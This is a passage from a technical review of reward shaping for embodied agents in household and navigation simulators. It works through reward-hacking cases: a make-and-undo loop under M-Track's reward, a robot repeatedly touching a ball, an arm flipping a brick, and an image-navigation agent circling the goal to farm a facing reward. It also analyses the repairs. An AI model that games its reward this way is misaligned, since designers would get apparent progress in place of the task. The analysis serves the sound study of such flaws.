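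The code probably did check that the agent could see the object. M-Track's detector determines whether an object is within reach only after finding it in the image, and Song and colleagues state that the term is meant to make the agent face the object. A printed formula can differ from the code that ran. Hong and colleagues' progress formula, as printed, rewards moving away from the target, although their explanation shows that they meant the opposite.

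**Only the reference action counts as correct, even when other actions would also work.** Suppose the task is to heat a potato and the reference begins with picking it up. An agent could sensibly open the microwave first so that it can put the potato straight in, but it would lose a point for not matching the reference and another if the potato is out of reach.

Song and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in M-Track, which treats milestones as hard constraints although some tasks can be done in more than one order. They suggest softening the constraints, but consider such tasks uncommon in ALFRED. Even in ALFRED, though, a room may contain several suitable objects. *ESCAPE*, a more recent ALFRED system, has a component that detects a second potato on the way to the first and takes the nearer one. A navigation term tied to the first potato would penalise that shortcut whenever it led the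 agent away from its original target.

The reference can also let the agent earn reward by repeatedly making and undoing a mistake, if the program recalculates the reference from the current state of the room. For example, an agent holding the potato in front of the microwave might put it on the counter. That interaction is wrong (−1), but the agent's current target, the microwave, is visible and within reach (+1), so the two rewards cancel out. The correct interaction is now to pick the potato up again, which earns 2 points. The agent could repeat this until the episode ends, gaining 2 points each time, unless the reward counts only new interactions.

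### What the imitation loss adds

Song and colleagues did not train their agents on this reward alone. They combined it with behaviour cloning, in which the agent learns to copy the demonstrations, and with a separate loss for choosing the right object. *Multimodal Transformer with Variable-length Memory for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) gives the usual way of combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Leaving out a further term specific to that model, the quantity to minimize is

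$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^* \mid s_t) \; - \; \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t.$$

The first sum is the imitation loss, where $a_t^*$ is the demonstrator's action and λ is the weight on imitation. The second sum is the policy-gradient term, where $a_t$ is the action the agent took and $\hat{A}_t$ is that action's advantage.

The imitation loss lets the agent learn from demonstrations even when all its own attempts go badly. It also discourages the agent from drifting away from the demonstrated behavior. If the agent gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.5, that action adds about 0.69 to the loss, before multiplying by λ. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The demonstrations contain many turns, so an agent that started to avoid turning because each turn reduces its reward by one point would incur a higher imitation loss.

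Without imitation, this reward could teach an untrained agent to stop immediately. Suppose an agent chooses uniformly at random among ALFRED's 13 actions, half its forward steps bring it closer, and none of its interactions is right. Forward steps then average zero, each of the four turning and looking actions loses 1 point, and each of the seven interactions loses 2, so the average loss is 18/12 = 1.5 points per action other than "stop". The agent takes 12 such actions on average before it stops, so it loses about 18 points, plus 3 for failing. Stopping at once would lose it only 3. Learning to do so would greatly improve its score early in training, and the navigation agents that Jain and colleagues trained without shaping did learn to stop immediately. Copying the demonstrations makes this outcome much less likely.

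When an agent is trained on both the imitation loss and the reward, the imitation loss may suppress behaviour that the reward would otherwise encourage. Sensible behaviour from such an agent therefore doesn't show that the reward would be safe by itself.

Newer systems often train a model on examples first and then apply reinforcement learning. In *RoboGPT-R1* (2025), training on examples alone raised average success from 1.33% to 42.00% on EB-ALFRED, a variant of the ALFRED benchmark for language-model agents. Success on long chores was still only 26% after this stage, and reinforcement learning then made its largest gains on those chores.

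### What the ablation measured

Song and colleagues tested the value of reinforcement learning by training each agent with and without it. The table gives success rates on the validation tasks from before they added the tracker or trained the object detector further on ALFRED images.

| Agent | New rooms, imitation only | New rooms, with reinforcement learning | Familiar rooms, imitation only | Familiar rooms, with reinforcement learning |
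|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.82% | 8.03% | 9.26% | 11.88% |
| VLN-BERT | 3.66% | 9.37% | 14.51% | 16.83% |

Of the 821 validation tasks in new rooms, the LSTM agent went from completing about 15 to about 66, and the VLN-BERT agent from about 30 to about 77. Gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in familiar rooms were less than half as large. This would make sense if imitation alone had mostly taught the agents to repeat routes through rooms they knew, and practice had made them better at handling new ones. The figures may be slightly too high, because Song and colleagues also used the tasks in new rooms to choose which version of each model to keep.

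This comparison switches the whole reward on or off, so it shows that reinforcement learning with these four terms helped, but not which terms were responsible. The navigation term might have produced nearly all of the gain, while the visibility term added nothing or did harm. Part of the gain may also come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from shaping, because it lets an agent see the results of its own mistakes, which copying demonstrations does not. Separating these effects would require training the same agent with the stopping reward alone and then with different combinations of the other three terms.

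Neither of the two experiments in the paper's Appendix D includes such a test. One breaks down M-Track's results by type of chore. The other classifies the first serious error in each validation task in new rooms, and it gives a little indirect evidence about exploitation. The LSTM agent trained with the reward but without the tracker repeated the same sequence of actions endlessly in 249 of 820 tasks, and the VLN-BERT agent did so in 225.

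In 183 of the LSTM agent's 249 cases of endless repetition, the agent had never come close to the target. Under the reward formulas, repeating actions far from the target earns nothing from the navigation term and usually loses points, so the agent was probably stuck rather than collecting a shaping reward. The other 66 cases, in which the agent reached the object but failed to act on it, are harder to interpret. The agent may have learned to stay near the object, or it may have been unable to carry out the interaction. Matching figures for agents trained without the reward would help to tell these two explanations apart, but there are none.

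### ALFRED since 2022

On the official test in new rooms, the VLN-BERT agent trained with the reward completed 12.23% of the chores. Adding the tracker raised this to 16.29%, which equalled the best published result at the time. Later systems have scored much higher, though still well below the 91% that people complete. In April 2026, *ESCAPE* reached 60.79% with step-by-step instructions and 56.04% with only the goal. A month later, *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported 47.61% and 44.79% in the same two settings. In October, *AtomTree* reached 41.20% with only the goal, using a general language model as its planner and no training on ALFRED demonstrations.

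Scores on EB-ALFRED, such as the average of 65.2% that *ERA* reports for a small vision-language model, do not belong in the same ranking. *RoboAgent* (2026) points out that EB-ALFRED lets the agent approach any object with a single "find" action and tests it in rooms like those it trained in. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) ran nine of the newest general-purpose models on ALFRED chores, limiting each task to eight rounds of model output, 120 actions and 20 minutes. On one chore involving a remote control and a lamp, the larger of two Qwen models finished after five rounds, while the smaller one used all eight.

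The leading systems built specifically for ALFRED still have to get into position before they act, but they no longer learn to do so from a shaped reward. *ESCAPE* builds a map of the room, and an ordinary path-finding algorithm works out the turns and steps. A separate network uses the camera image and the map to predict which objects the agent could handle from where it stands. M-Track's visibility term rewarded nearly the same condition, but this network learns it from 332,432 labeled images. Removing the policy that relies on this network lowered success on validation tasks in new rooms from 61.27% to 57.13%.

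Gong and colleagues use a similar network to check each basic action before the agent carries it out. If the agent is about to pick up a knife from too far away, the network replaces the pick-up with a step forward, and if the camera points too low for the agent to put a pan in the fridge, it makes the agent look up. Without this check, success in new rooms fell from 47.61% to 45.20%.

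## Rewards for touching and handling objects

M-Track's interaction reward relies on a reference that gives the correct interaction at each moment. Without such a reference, designers reward contact with objects more loosely and must decide which contacts count. This decision matters because an agent can easily undo and repeat many household actions.

Suppose an agent opens and closes the same drawer for 256 steps, and every attempt succeeds. The table shows what it would earn under five rules, with a basic bonus of 1 point.

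| What earns the bonus | What the program checks | What it encourages | Reward for 256 steps at the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contact | Whether the action succeeded | Repeating the easiest contact | 256 |
| Every contact, with the nth success earning 1/√n | How often this action has succeeded on this object | Variety, but also repetition | About 42 |
| The first contact | Whether this is the first success | Trying many different things | 2 |
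| The first contact, weighted by context | Also which objects are in hand or nearby | Bringing together objects that people use together | 0 to 2, with one such object |
| A subgoal | Whether a condition of the task has become true for the first time | Progress on the task | 0, or 1 if the task needs an open drawer |

All these checks can use the simulator's records, which identify the object correctly, whereas a trained model that judges images can mistake one object for another.

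### Rewarding every contact

A well-known failure of a contact reward involved a soccer robot. Ng, Harada and Russell report in their paper on potential-based shaping that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it over and over. Kicking the ball towards the goal would have interrupted the touches while the robot caught up with it.

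This account is second-hand. Andre and Teller (1999) don't mention the incident in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, but they describe a reward that would have prevented it. They evolved a team of eleven simulated players using genetic programming, which repeatedly selects the better programs from a population and recombines them. Getting closer to the ball could improve a player's score by at most 0.001 and kicking it by at most 0.01, whereas a goal was worth 1. Each rewarded behavior outweighed all the lesser ones combined, so a team that had learned to score gained almost nothing from extra kicks.

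In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller add that a kick improved the score only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, so just touching the ball would have earned nothing. Genetic programming can use such tiny rewards because it only has to rank the teams, and a difference of 0.001 still separates two teams that never score a goal. The resulting team finished in the middle of the rankings at the RoboCup-98 simulator competition, with one win, one draw and one loss.

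### Rewarding only the first contact

Nagarajan and Grauman (2020), in *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, dealt with repetition by rewarding each interaction only once. In their task, interaction exploration, an agent enters an unfamiliar kitchen and has to discover what it can do there. If action $a$ succeeds on object $o$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c(a,o) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

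where $c(a,o)$ counts the earlier successes of that action on that object. Opening the fridge earns 1 point and closing it earns another, but opening it again earns nothing.

The agent can take, put, open, close, switch on, switch off or slice whatever is in the centre of its view, and it finds out only whether the attempt worked. A second network uses these attempts to learn which parts of an image allow which actions. For each attempt, the program labels the area within 20 centimetres of the target point as a success or a failure in every frame where that point is visible. The policy receives the network's predictions along with the camera image, so after opening one cupboard, the agent can recognise other handles as things to pull, even from across the room.

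Nagarajan and Grauman compared this agent with one trained on a visibility reward. The second agent earned a point each time it came within 1.5 metres of a new object and had it in the centre of its view. An object counted as central if at least 30% of it lay inside a box in the middle of the image, or if it filled at least 30% of the box. This reward is close to M-Track's visibility condition, except that each object counts only once. It did not teach the agent to handle anything, so they programmed the agent to try every interaction in turn when it reached a new object.

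In five new kitchens, with 1,024 steps per run, the interaction agent completed 22.2% of the possible interactions, compared with 16.8% for the visibility agent and 9.8% for a random agent. Only 8.5% of the interaction agent's attempted interactions succeeded, though this was about twice the visibility agent's 4.2%. *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map* (2025) attributes the low rate to the agent's lack of an explicit map, without which it cannot tell whether it has met an object before. This is a particular problem with a once-only reward, because the same action on the same drawer earns 1 point or nothing depending on what the agent did earlier.

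**A once-only reward still favours easy interactions.** Slicing an apple earns the same single point as opening a drawer, but to slice it the agent must first find and pick up a knife. The trained agent completed 0.06% of the possible slicing interactions, compared with 0.44% for the random agent.

Nagarajan and Grauman also tried the 1/√n bonus from the table, which shrinks with repetition but never reaches zero. The once-only bonus led to more distinct interactions. This is weak evidence that it is better in general, because it directly rewards the number of distinct interactions.

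Success on real tasks is the more useful test of the practice. Nagarajan and Grauman removed the exploration bonus and trained part of each policy further on four chores, with 10 points for each subgoal. The table gives success rates.

| Earlier training | Take an object out of a drawer or cabinet | Put one away | Wash an object | Heat a pan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75% | 6.25% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
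| Visibility reward | 18.50% | 10.75% | 0.75% | 0.50% |
| First-contact reward | 27.25% | 27.00% | 3.75% | 19.00% |

Practice at getting objects into view helped the agent with the two chores that involve drawers and cabinets, but not with washing an object or heating a pan, which require putting something in the right place and then operating a tap or a burner. Practice at handling objects helped with all four chores, although the agent still rarely washed an object.

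Nagarajan and Grauman warn that an agent that interacts with everything may damage its surroundings or itself. This would be a risk on a real robot, but not in a simulator.

### Keeping the bonus while the agent learns a task

In those experiments, the agent no longer received the bonus when it learned its task. In *Shaping embodied agent behavior with activity-context priors from egocentric video*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2021) tested bonuses that remain while the agent learns the task. They trained agents on seven kitchen tasks with 10 points for success and a penalty of 0.01 for every other step, and compared several bonuses added to this reward. The table shows success rates in new kitchens, averaged over three training runs.

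| Task | Task reward only | Bonus for new objects in view | Bonus for first contacts | Bonus for first contacts, weighted by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put food or a container in the fridge | 12% | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| Store an object in a drawer | 0% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Heat a pan | 1% | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| Wash an object | 35% | 43% | 19% | 53% |
| Slice food | 30% | 29% | 26% | 36% |
| Put food in a pot or pan | 22% | 33% | 19% | 26% |
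| Throw an object away | 14% | 25% | 2% | 13% |

With the plain first-contact bonus, agents did worse on five of the seven tasks than with no bonus. Several of these differences are within the variation between runs, but the drop from 14% to 2% on the task of throwing an object away is too large to dismiss. The agents tended to pick up and put down one object after another, which earned the bonus without advancing the task.

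A short calculation shows why this can pay even when each contact counts only once. Suppose the agent can finish the task now for a reward of $R$, which ends the episode. Alternatively, it can make a detour of $k$ steps, collect a bonus $b$ and then finish. The second plan is worth $\gamma^k(b + R)$, so the detour is better when

$$b > R\,(\gamma^{-k} - 1).$$

With a task reward of 10, a bonus of 1 and γ at 0.99, a detour is worthwhile if it takes at most nine steps, or eight with the step penalty included. The next drawer is often closer than that. Each contact earns the bonus only once, so the detours run out, but a large kitchen can have enough of them to last until the episode ends.

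Once-only bonuses also fail one of the conditions for potential-based shaping, which is that the potential must be zero when the episode ends. Each bonus equals the increase in a score that counts the agent's discoveries, so repeating a loop adds no further bonus. But the agent keeps this score at the end of the episode, so it does not meet the condition.

It is possible to put a limit on the harm. Let $B$ be the most that an agent can collect in bonuses in one episode, and let $p^*$ be the highest success rate that any policy can reach. Ignoring discounting and the step penalty, the most successful policy earns at least $p^*R$. The policy that is best for the combined reward must earn at least as much. If its success rate is $p$, it earns at most $pR + B$, and therefore

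$$p \ge p^* - \frac{B}{R}.$$

With a task reward of 10, bonuses that total at most 1 can lower the best policy's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. If the bonuses can total 10, this limit rises to 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing. At 1 point per contact, ten different contacts are enough to reach that total, and Nagarajan and Grauman's simulator recognised about 105 valid combinations of action and object.

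### Learning from video which contacts matter

The last column of the table shows Nagarajan and Grauman's remedy, which is to give a larger bonus for an interaction when the right objects are nearby. They learned which objects belong together from 55 hours of video that people had recorded with head-mounted cameras while working in their own kitchens. A detector found the objects in contact with the person's hands. For each pair of objects, the program then computed a compatibility score

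$$\phi(o, o') = \frac{S(o, o')}{\sum_k S(o, k)},$$

where $S(o, o')$ adds up, over all the video clips, the share of frames in which the person was using both objects. If the totals for a pan were 30 with the stove, 15 with the sink and 5 with everything else, its score would be 0.6 with the stove and 0.3 with the sink. Objects that merely stood in the background did not count.

During training, the program tracks where the agent puts things. The first time the agent succeeds in an interaction with an object, it earns the sum of that object's compatibility scores with whatever the agent is holding or has put down within half a metre. The program scales the scores so that the best partner contributes 1 point. Turning on the tap therefore earns more with a cup in the sink than with a book beside it.

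This rule rewards the right order as well as the right combination. An agent that turns on the tap before placing the cup earns little, and turning it on again afterward earns nothing because the agent has already used up the bonus for that action. A plain first-contact bonus gives the agent the same point in either order.

The weighted bonus had the highest success rates in the table on the first five tasks. The visibility bonus worked better for throwing an object away and putting food in a pan, probably because the main difficulty in those tasks is finding one particular place. Combining the two bonuses at half weight raised success on those tasks to 26% and 41%, but lowered success at storing objects in drawers from 12% to 5%.

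To test whether the video mattered, Nagarajan and Grauman replaced the learned scores with simpler ones. With equal scores for all pairs of objects, success at throwing things away fell to 2%, the same as with the plain first-contact bonus, so it matters which objects the bonus favours. But scores based on which objects appear together in still photographs did about as well as the video scores on several tasks, and better on putting food in the fridge (33% against 26%). The video scores had their clearest advantage in storing objects (12% against 2%), although the 12% had an error margin of 7 points.

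Changing the network made about as much difference as changing the reward. When Nagarajan and Grauman replaced the policy's memory module with a simpler one, the agent with no bonus went from 7% to 31% on putting food in the fridge, and the agent with the weighted bonus went from 30% to 52%. These figures are averages of only two runs, but they suggest that a shaping reward can partly make up for a network that learns poorly. A comparison on one network may therefore overstate or understate what the reward contributes.

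### Rewarding subgoals

If the designer can list the conditions that make up the task, they can give the bonus only for contacts that meet one of them. *ERA* uses this method to train a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and here writes out its reasoning and next action. On the chores in EB-ALFRED, the model earns 4 points for success and 1 point the first time it meets each condition, and it loses 0.5 for an invalid action. Invalid actions include picking up an object while holding another and trying to open a door that is already open.

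Under this rule, an agent must complete the chore to earn every available bonus, because a finished chore meets all the conditions. Opening unrelated drawers earns nothing. By contrast, most first-contact bonuses reward actions that aren't needed to reach the goal.

*ERA* tested the parts of the reward separately on types of task that the model had not trained on. The table shows average success rates. The second column is for EB-Manipulation, in which the model controls a robot arm.

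| Training | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 32.3% |
| Success reward only | 46% | 41.7% |
| Success and subgoals | 49% | 42.8% |
| Success and behaviour | 47% | 41.7% |
| All three | 60% | 43.8% |

In the household chores, reinforcement learning with only the success reward brought no improvement. Adding either the subgoal reward or the penalty changed the result by at most 3 points, but adding both raised it by 14. One explanation is that the subgoal reward shows the agent where to go while the penalty discourages it from getting there by trial and error. With only 100 test tasks, the 14-point difference is about twice its standard error. The evidence that the full reward helps is fairly convincing, but the evidence that both additions are needed is weaker.

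With the robot arm, the success reward alone produced most of the gain. *ERA* suggests this is because the arm's tasks are short, some taking only four or five steps, so it is easier to work out which actions led to success.

The behaviour reward for the arm is riskier than the one for chores. At each turn, the model describes the objects in front of it and earns 0.5 points if more than 75% of the description is correct. An episode can last 15 turns, so descriptions can earn up to 7.5 points, compared with 3 for success. Ignoring discounting, finishing with more than six turns left lowers the agent's total reward if it would have described the scene correctly in those turns. This conflicts with *ERA*'s advice that the success reward should exceed everything else an agent can collect. *ERA* does not report that the model delayed finishing, and success rose during training. The model may not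 have discovered in 50 rounds of training that delaying earns more reward.

**Once-only subgoal rewards do little to enforce the right order.** Suppose the instruction is to wash an apple and put it in the fridge, and γ is 0.99. An agent that washes the apple on turn 5 and puts it away on turn 11 earns about 5.48 points. An agent that puts the dirty apple in the fridge on turn 5, takes it out and washes it by turn 11, and puts it back on turn 16 earns about 5.31. The difference of 0.17 is about a third of the penalty for one invalid action, and the second agent can do all of this without taking any invalid actions. If a step can't be reversed, the wrong order can make the chore impossible, but the agent keeps the points for the conditions it has already met.

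### When the reward measures the wrong event

Counting an event only once does not help if the program detects the wrong event. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to do this. It earned a reward of 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking it.

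The program checked the brick's height rather than detecting the grasp directly, since the brick should not rise that far unless the arm is holding it. At one stage of designing the reward, Popov and colleagues measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. They don't specify the point, but if it was on the underside, for example, flipping the brick would have raised that point while the brick stayed on the table.

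In this case, the arm could exploit the error without repeating any action. Giving the grasping reward only once would have reduced the total reward for the flip. But the flip would still have earned as much as a real grasp and would probably have been easier to learn, so the remedy was to measure the right point.

Even a correct height measurement does not guarantee a useful grasp. In another early version, the arm learned to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. It still earned the full grasping reward, because that reward did not depend on whether the arm could then stack the brick.

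In a third failure, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it. The rewards applied on every step, and the grasping reward stopped shortly before the stacking reward began. This gap is unimportant for a skilled arm, because a stacked brick earns four times as much reward per step as a held one, but it is an obstacle for an arm that is still learning to stack. If a failed attempt means losing the brick for the rest of the episode, trying to stack is better than holding on only when more than one attempt in four succeeds. An arm that has never stacked a brick is far below that rate, and it can't improve without trying.

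Popov and colleagues found that the arm usually learned only as much of the task as the rewards guided it through. With the stacking reward alone, it learned nothing useful. With a reward for grasping as well, it learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still did not stack. It learned the whole task only when they also rewarded it for bringing the held brick closer to where it belonged.

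## Rewards for facing the goal, and an agent that exploited one

M-Track's visibility reward gave credit for having the target within reach and in view. In image-goal navigation the goal is a photograph, so a designer can also reward the agent for pointing its camera the same way the photographer did. *Zero Experience Required* (Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman, 2022) introduced such a facing reward, which later papers call the ZER reward. A year later, another group found that its agent had learned to collect this reward repeatedly without finishing the task. The group published the agent's path, its training curves and a repaired formula, so readers can work out in some detail what went wrong.

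### The view reward

The usual navigation reward depends only on the agent's position. Al-Halah and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is a photo of an oven. The agent can stop near the oven while looking at a book on the counter and still receive the full reward for success. It may then learn to associate the photo with the book. This mattered to them because they wanted to reuse the trained agent to search for other things, such as named objects and types of room.

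Their reward at each step is

$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) + [d_t \le 1]\,(\alpha_{t-1} - \alpha_t) - 0.01.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the goal in metres and α is the angle, in radians, between the agent's view and the view in the photo. The square bracket equals 1 when the agent is within a metre of the goal and 0 otherwise. Turning 30 degrees towards the photo's direction therefore earns π/6, or about 0.52, within a metre of the goal and nothing farther away. Turning 30 degrees away within that metre loses the same amount.

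Stopping within a metre of the goal earns 5, plus another 5 if the angle is at most 25 degrees. The agent looking at the book would now get 5 instead of 10. If it turned to the oven before stopping, it would get the other 5 and some reward for the turn.

Al-Halah and colleagues tested the view reward together with view augmentation, which gave the agent a photo taken at the goal position in a random direction in each training episode, so the same place could look different from one episode to the next. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, tested it on 4,200 episodes in 14 new buildings, and averaged the results over three runs. The last column, SPL divided by SR, is the average efficiency of the agent's route in successful episodes, where 1 is the shortest possible route.

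| Training | SR | SPL | SPL ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward only | 22.6 | 18.0 | 0.80 |
| With view augmentation | 22.0 | 18.8 | 0.85 |
| With view reward | 24.4 | 17.3 | 0.71 |
| With both | 29.2 | 21.6 | 0.74 |

The view reward raised the success rate by 1.8 points on its own and slightly lowered SPL. It raised the success rate by 7.2 points when added to view augmentation. The gain was largest for goals 3 to 5 metres away, where success rose from 18.5% to 29.6%. Success rose from 10.7% to 18.2% for goals 5 to 10 metres away, and only from 37.0% to 39.7% for goals within 3 metres.

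This is decent evidence that the view reward helped, but either the reward for turning or the extra 5 points for stopping at the right angle could be responsible for most of the gain.

The agents trained with the view reward also took less efficient routes when they succeeded. Efficiency fell even on the shortest routes, from 0.86 to 0.72 when the view reward was added to view augmentation, so the drop doesn't seem to be only because their extra successes came from harder episodes. Either more thorough searching or walking in and out of the goal area before stopping could produce these scores.

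### In, turn, out, turn back

In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained a much larger agent for the same task, with about 179 million parameters. Its vision network was ViT-Base, a transformer that divides an image into patches. They first trained this network on 1.45 million indoor images by hiding three quarters of each image and having the network fill in the hidden part. Then they trained the agent by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps.

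With the ZER reward, training went well for about 300 million steps. Then the training reward shot up, while SR and SPL in the validation buildings dropped sharply. The agent had learned to enter the one-metre circle, turn to face the goal, leave the circle, turn back and enter again. It never ended the episode, so it didn't complete the task.

The loop works because the agent earns reward for turning towards the photo's direction inside the circle but isn't penalised for turning away outside it. Suppose the photo was taken facing east, and the agent is standing 0.9 metres east of where it was taken, facing west. The agent turns in steps of 30 degrees and walks in steps of 25 centimetres.

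| Actions | Angle to the photo's view afterwards | Angle reward | Distance reward | Step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six turns inside the circle | 0° | +3.14 | 0 | −0.06 |
| One step east, out of the circle | 0° | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Six turns outside the circle | 180° | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| One step west, into the circle | 180° | 0 | +0.25 | −0.01 |
| One lap, 14 steps | 180° | +3.14 | 0 | −0.14 |

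The agent earns π − 0.14, or about 3.0, per lap. It earns 10 for a perfect stop, but only once, so four laps give it more reward than stopping.

The episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, enough for 71 laps and a total reward of about 213. An agent that needed 60 steps to reach the goal would still have time for 67 laps and a reward of about 201, twenty times the reward for a perfect stop.

The agent would earn even more by looping until just before the time limit and then stopping. Looping earns about 0.21 per step, so stopping increases its return only if fewer than about 47 steps remain. That moment is hard to judge because the agent has a camera and a memory but no clock, and the 10 points for stopping would add only about 5% to its return. If the agent could have kept track of time, the success rate might have stayed high, but SPL would still have fallen because each lap adds half a metre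 to the route.

Discounting doesn't fix the reward either. With γ at 0.99, an agent that has just turned to face the photo's direction could stop and collect the full 10.

| Plan | Discounted return from this point |
|---|---|
| Stop now | 10.0 |
| One lap, then stop | 11.4 |
| Loop forever | 20.4 |

Even one extra lap is an improvement, so the agent can discover the loop gradually. Stopping immediately is better than looping forever only if the discount factor is below about 0.98.

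Under ordinary settings, looping earns far more reward than stopping, so more training would probably just have made the agent better at looping. This is worse than the case of the bicycle that rode in circles, where circling was probably easier to find than the best policy but not better than it.

The example puts the agent in the best place for looping. It earns the full 3.14 only if it leaves the circle in the direction the photo faces. If it leaves at an angle β to that direction and comes back the opposite way, a lap earns π − 2β before step penalties, or about 1.05 at 60 degrees. Looping therefore yields a net reward almost anywhere in the half of the circle in front of the camera, unless a wall or furniture is in the way, though the reward shrinks towards the sides.

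### Which angle did the reward use?

Yadav and colleagues describe the angle in the ZER reward as the angle between the agent and the goal's location, but in the original formula, α is the angle between the agent's camera direction and that of the goal photo. For example, suppose the photo was taken facing east, and the agent stands east of where it was taken, also facing east. Then α is zero, but the angle to the goal's location is 180 degrees because the location is directly behind the agent.

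If the reward had used the angle to the location, the loop shouldn't have paid on open floor. The agent can only walk forwards, which means it has to point towards the centre of the circle to enter and away from it to leave. A step of 0.25 metres from the edge, at an angle θ to the centre, changes the squared distance by

$$0.0625 - 0.5\cos\theta.$$

This is positive only if θ is greater than about 83 degrees. The agent therefore needs a θ above that to get out and a θ no larger than that to get in. Starting further inside or further outside makes the requirement stricter. The agent always leaves pointing further from the goal than when it arrived, so the angle reward for the visit can't be positive. An agent that walks straight in, turns round and walks straight out loses 3.14 points, plus the step penalties.

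Obstacles allow some exceptions because the formula uses walking distance. An agent might face a goal on the other side of a thin wall while its walking distance to the goal increases. Such places are probably too rare to explain the agent's behaviour.

The training reward did rise when the agent started looping. The most likely explanation is that the program used the angle between the two views, as in the original formula, and that the paper's description is slightly imprecise.

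The printed formula is also imprecise about the extra 5 points for stopping at the right angle. It doesn't require the agent to be near the goal, although the text says that the angle rewards apply only inside the circle. Under the formula as printed, an agent could stop immediately and get the 5 points if it happened to be facing the right way. This would work about one time in seven, for an average of 0.7 points, so it wouldn't be an attractive strategy for an agent that can find its goal.

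### The repair

The repair by Yadav and colleagues is to define the angle everywhere. Inside the circle it keeps its usual value, and outside it is always π, the worst possible value:

$$\hat\alpha_t = \begin{cases} \alpha_t & \text{inside the circle} \\ \pi & \text{outside.} \end{cases}$$

The agent then receives $\hat\alpha_{t-1} - \hat\alpha_t$ on every step, wherever it is. In the example above, the agent still earns 3.14 from the six turns inside the circle. It now loses 3.14 when it steps out, because the angle rises from 0 to π. It earns nothing from the six turns outside, or from the step back in, because it re-enters facing the wrong way. Over the whole lap, the agent loses 0.14.

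The repair also removes a milder problem. Under the ZER reward, an agent that enters the circle facing the right way earns nothing for its angle, while one that enters facing the wrong way can earn 3.14 by turning round. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) had already warned that a reward of the same form could teach a household robot to arrive backwards at the places where it would pick up or put down objects. With the repaired angle, an agent that arrives facing the right way gets the 3.14 as soon as it enters, so it has no reason to arrive backwards.

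Yadav and colleagues present the repair as potential-based shaping, with the negative of the angle as the potential. But their formula takes the difference in potential without the discount factor, which can undo the theorem's guarantee. The loop might therefore return when later rewards are discounted.

With γ at 0.99, the six turns earn 3.06 in angle reward, and the step out loses only 2.96 because it comes later and is discounted more. The angle reward for a lap is therefore about +0.11. The distance reward adds −0.02 and the step penalty adds −0.13, for a total of −0.04. The total is negative only because of the step penalty. With γ at 0.98, it would be about +0.05.

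Fortunately, these gains can't add up to much. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of all the angle rewards is

$$\hat\alpha_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(\hat\alpha_1 + \gamma\hat\alpha_2 + \gamma^2\hat\alpha_3 + \dots\right).$$

The angles are never negative, so the total angle reward can't exceed the starting angle, which is at most 3.14, however much the agent loops. An agent already inside the circle and facing exactly the right way has a starting angle of zero, so it can't gain any net angle reward. Similarly, it can't gain more from the distance term than its remaining distance, which is at most 1 point. Stopping earns 10 points, more than the agent could gain from both terms by moving, so it should stop.

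Leaving out the discount factor is harmful when it rewards an agent for staying in a state with a high positive potential. Here the potential is always zero or negative. Compared with the correct formula, omitting the factor adds a penalty of up to 0.031 per step when the agent is outside the circle or facing the wrong way. This is up to three times the ordinary step penalty and, if anything, encourages the agent to hurry.

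The repaired reward breaks one more condition of the theorem, because the potential doesn't return to zero when the episode ends. An agent that finishes inside the circle and facing the right way keeps the 3.14 points it earned for its angle. This also seems harmless, because it adds to the reward for doing what the designer wanted. But since the theorem doesn't strictly apply, the reason to trust the repaired reward is the calculation above.

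### What the repair changed

Yadav and colleagues compared the two rewards on two agents. One was the large agent with the pretrained ViT-Base. The other had about 21.5 million parameters in total and used a ResNet, an older type of vision network, without pretraining.

| Agent | Reward | SR | SPL | SPL ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ZER | 60.6 | 27.9 | 0.46 |
| ResNet | Repaired | 59.9 | 33.5 | 0.56 |
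| Pretrained ViT-Base | ZER | 76.5 | 44.1 | 0.58 |
| Pretrained ViT-Base | Repaired | 82.0 | 58.7 | 0.72 |

The larger agent improved on both scores. The ResNet agent's success rate changed by only 0.7 points, about 29 of the 4,200 test episodes, which could easily be chance, but its routes became clearly more efficient. SPL is the more sensitive score here. If the goal is three metres away, six laps before stopping would double the length of the route and halve the credit for the success, but leave SR unchanged.

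The figures for the ZER reward probably overstate how well it works. Yadav and colleagues tested each agent every 25 million steps and reported the version with the highest success rate. For the large agent, that version was most likely from before the collapse, and the agent at the end of training was much worse.

The same procedure may also compare versions that had different amounts of useful training. If the best version under the ZER reward came from around 300 million steps, the best version under the repaired reward may have had up to 200 million more. That extra training could explain some of the 5.5-point difference in success. This hardly matters to a designer choosing between the two rewards, because being able to keep training is one of the benefits of the repair.

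### Does the flaw appear only at scale?

Why had nobody reported the loop earlier? Yadav and colleagues suggest that the flaw becomes apparent only when experiments are large enough.

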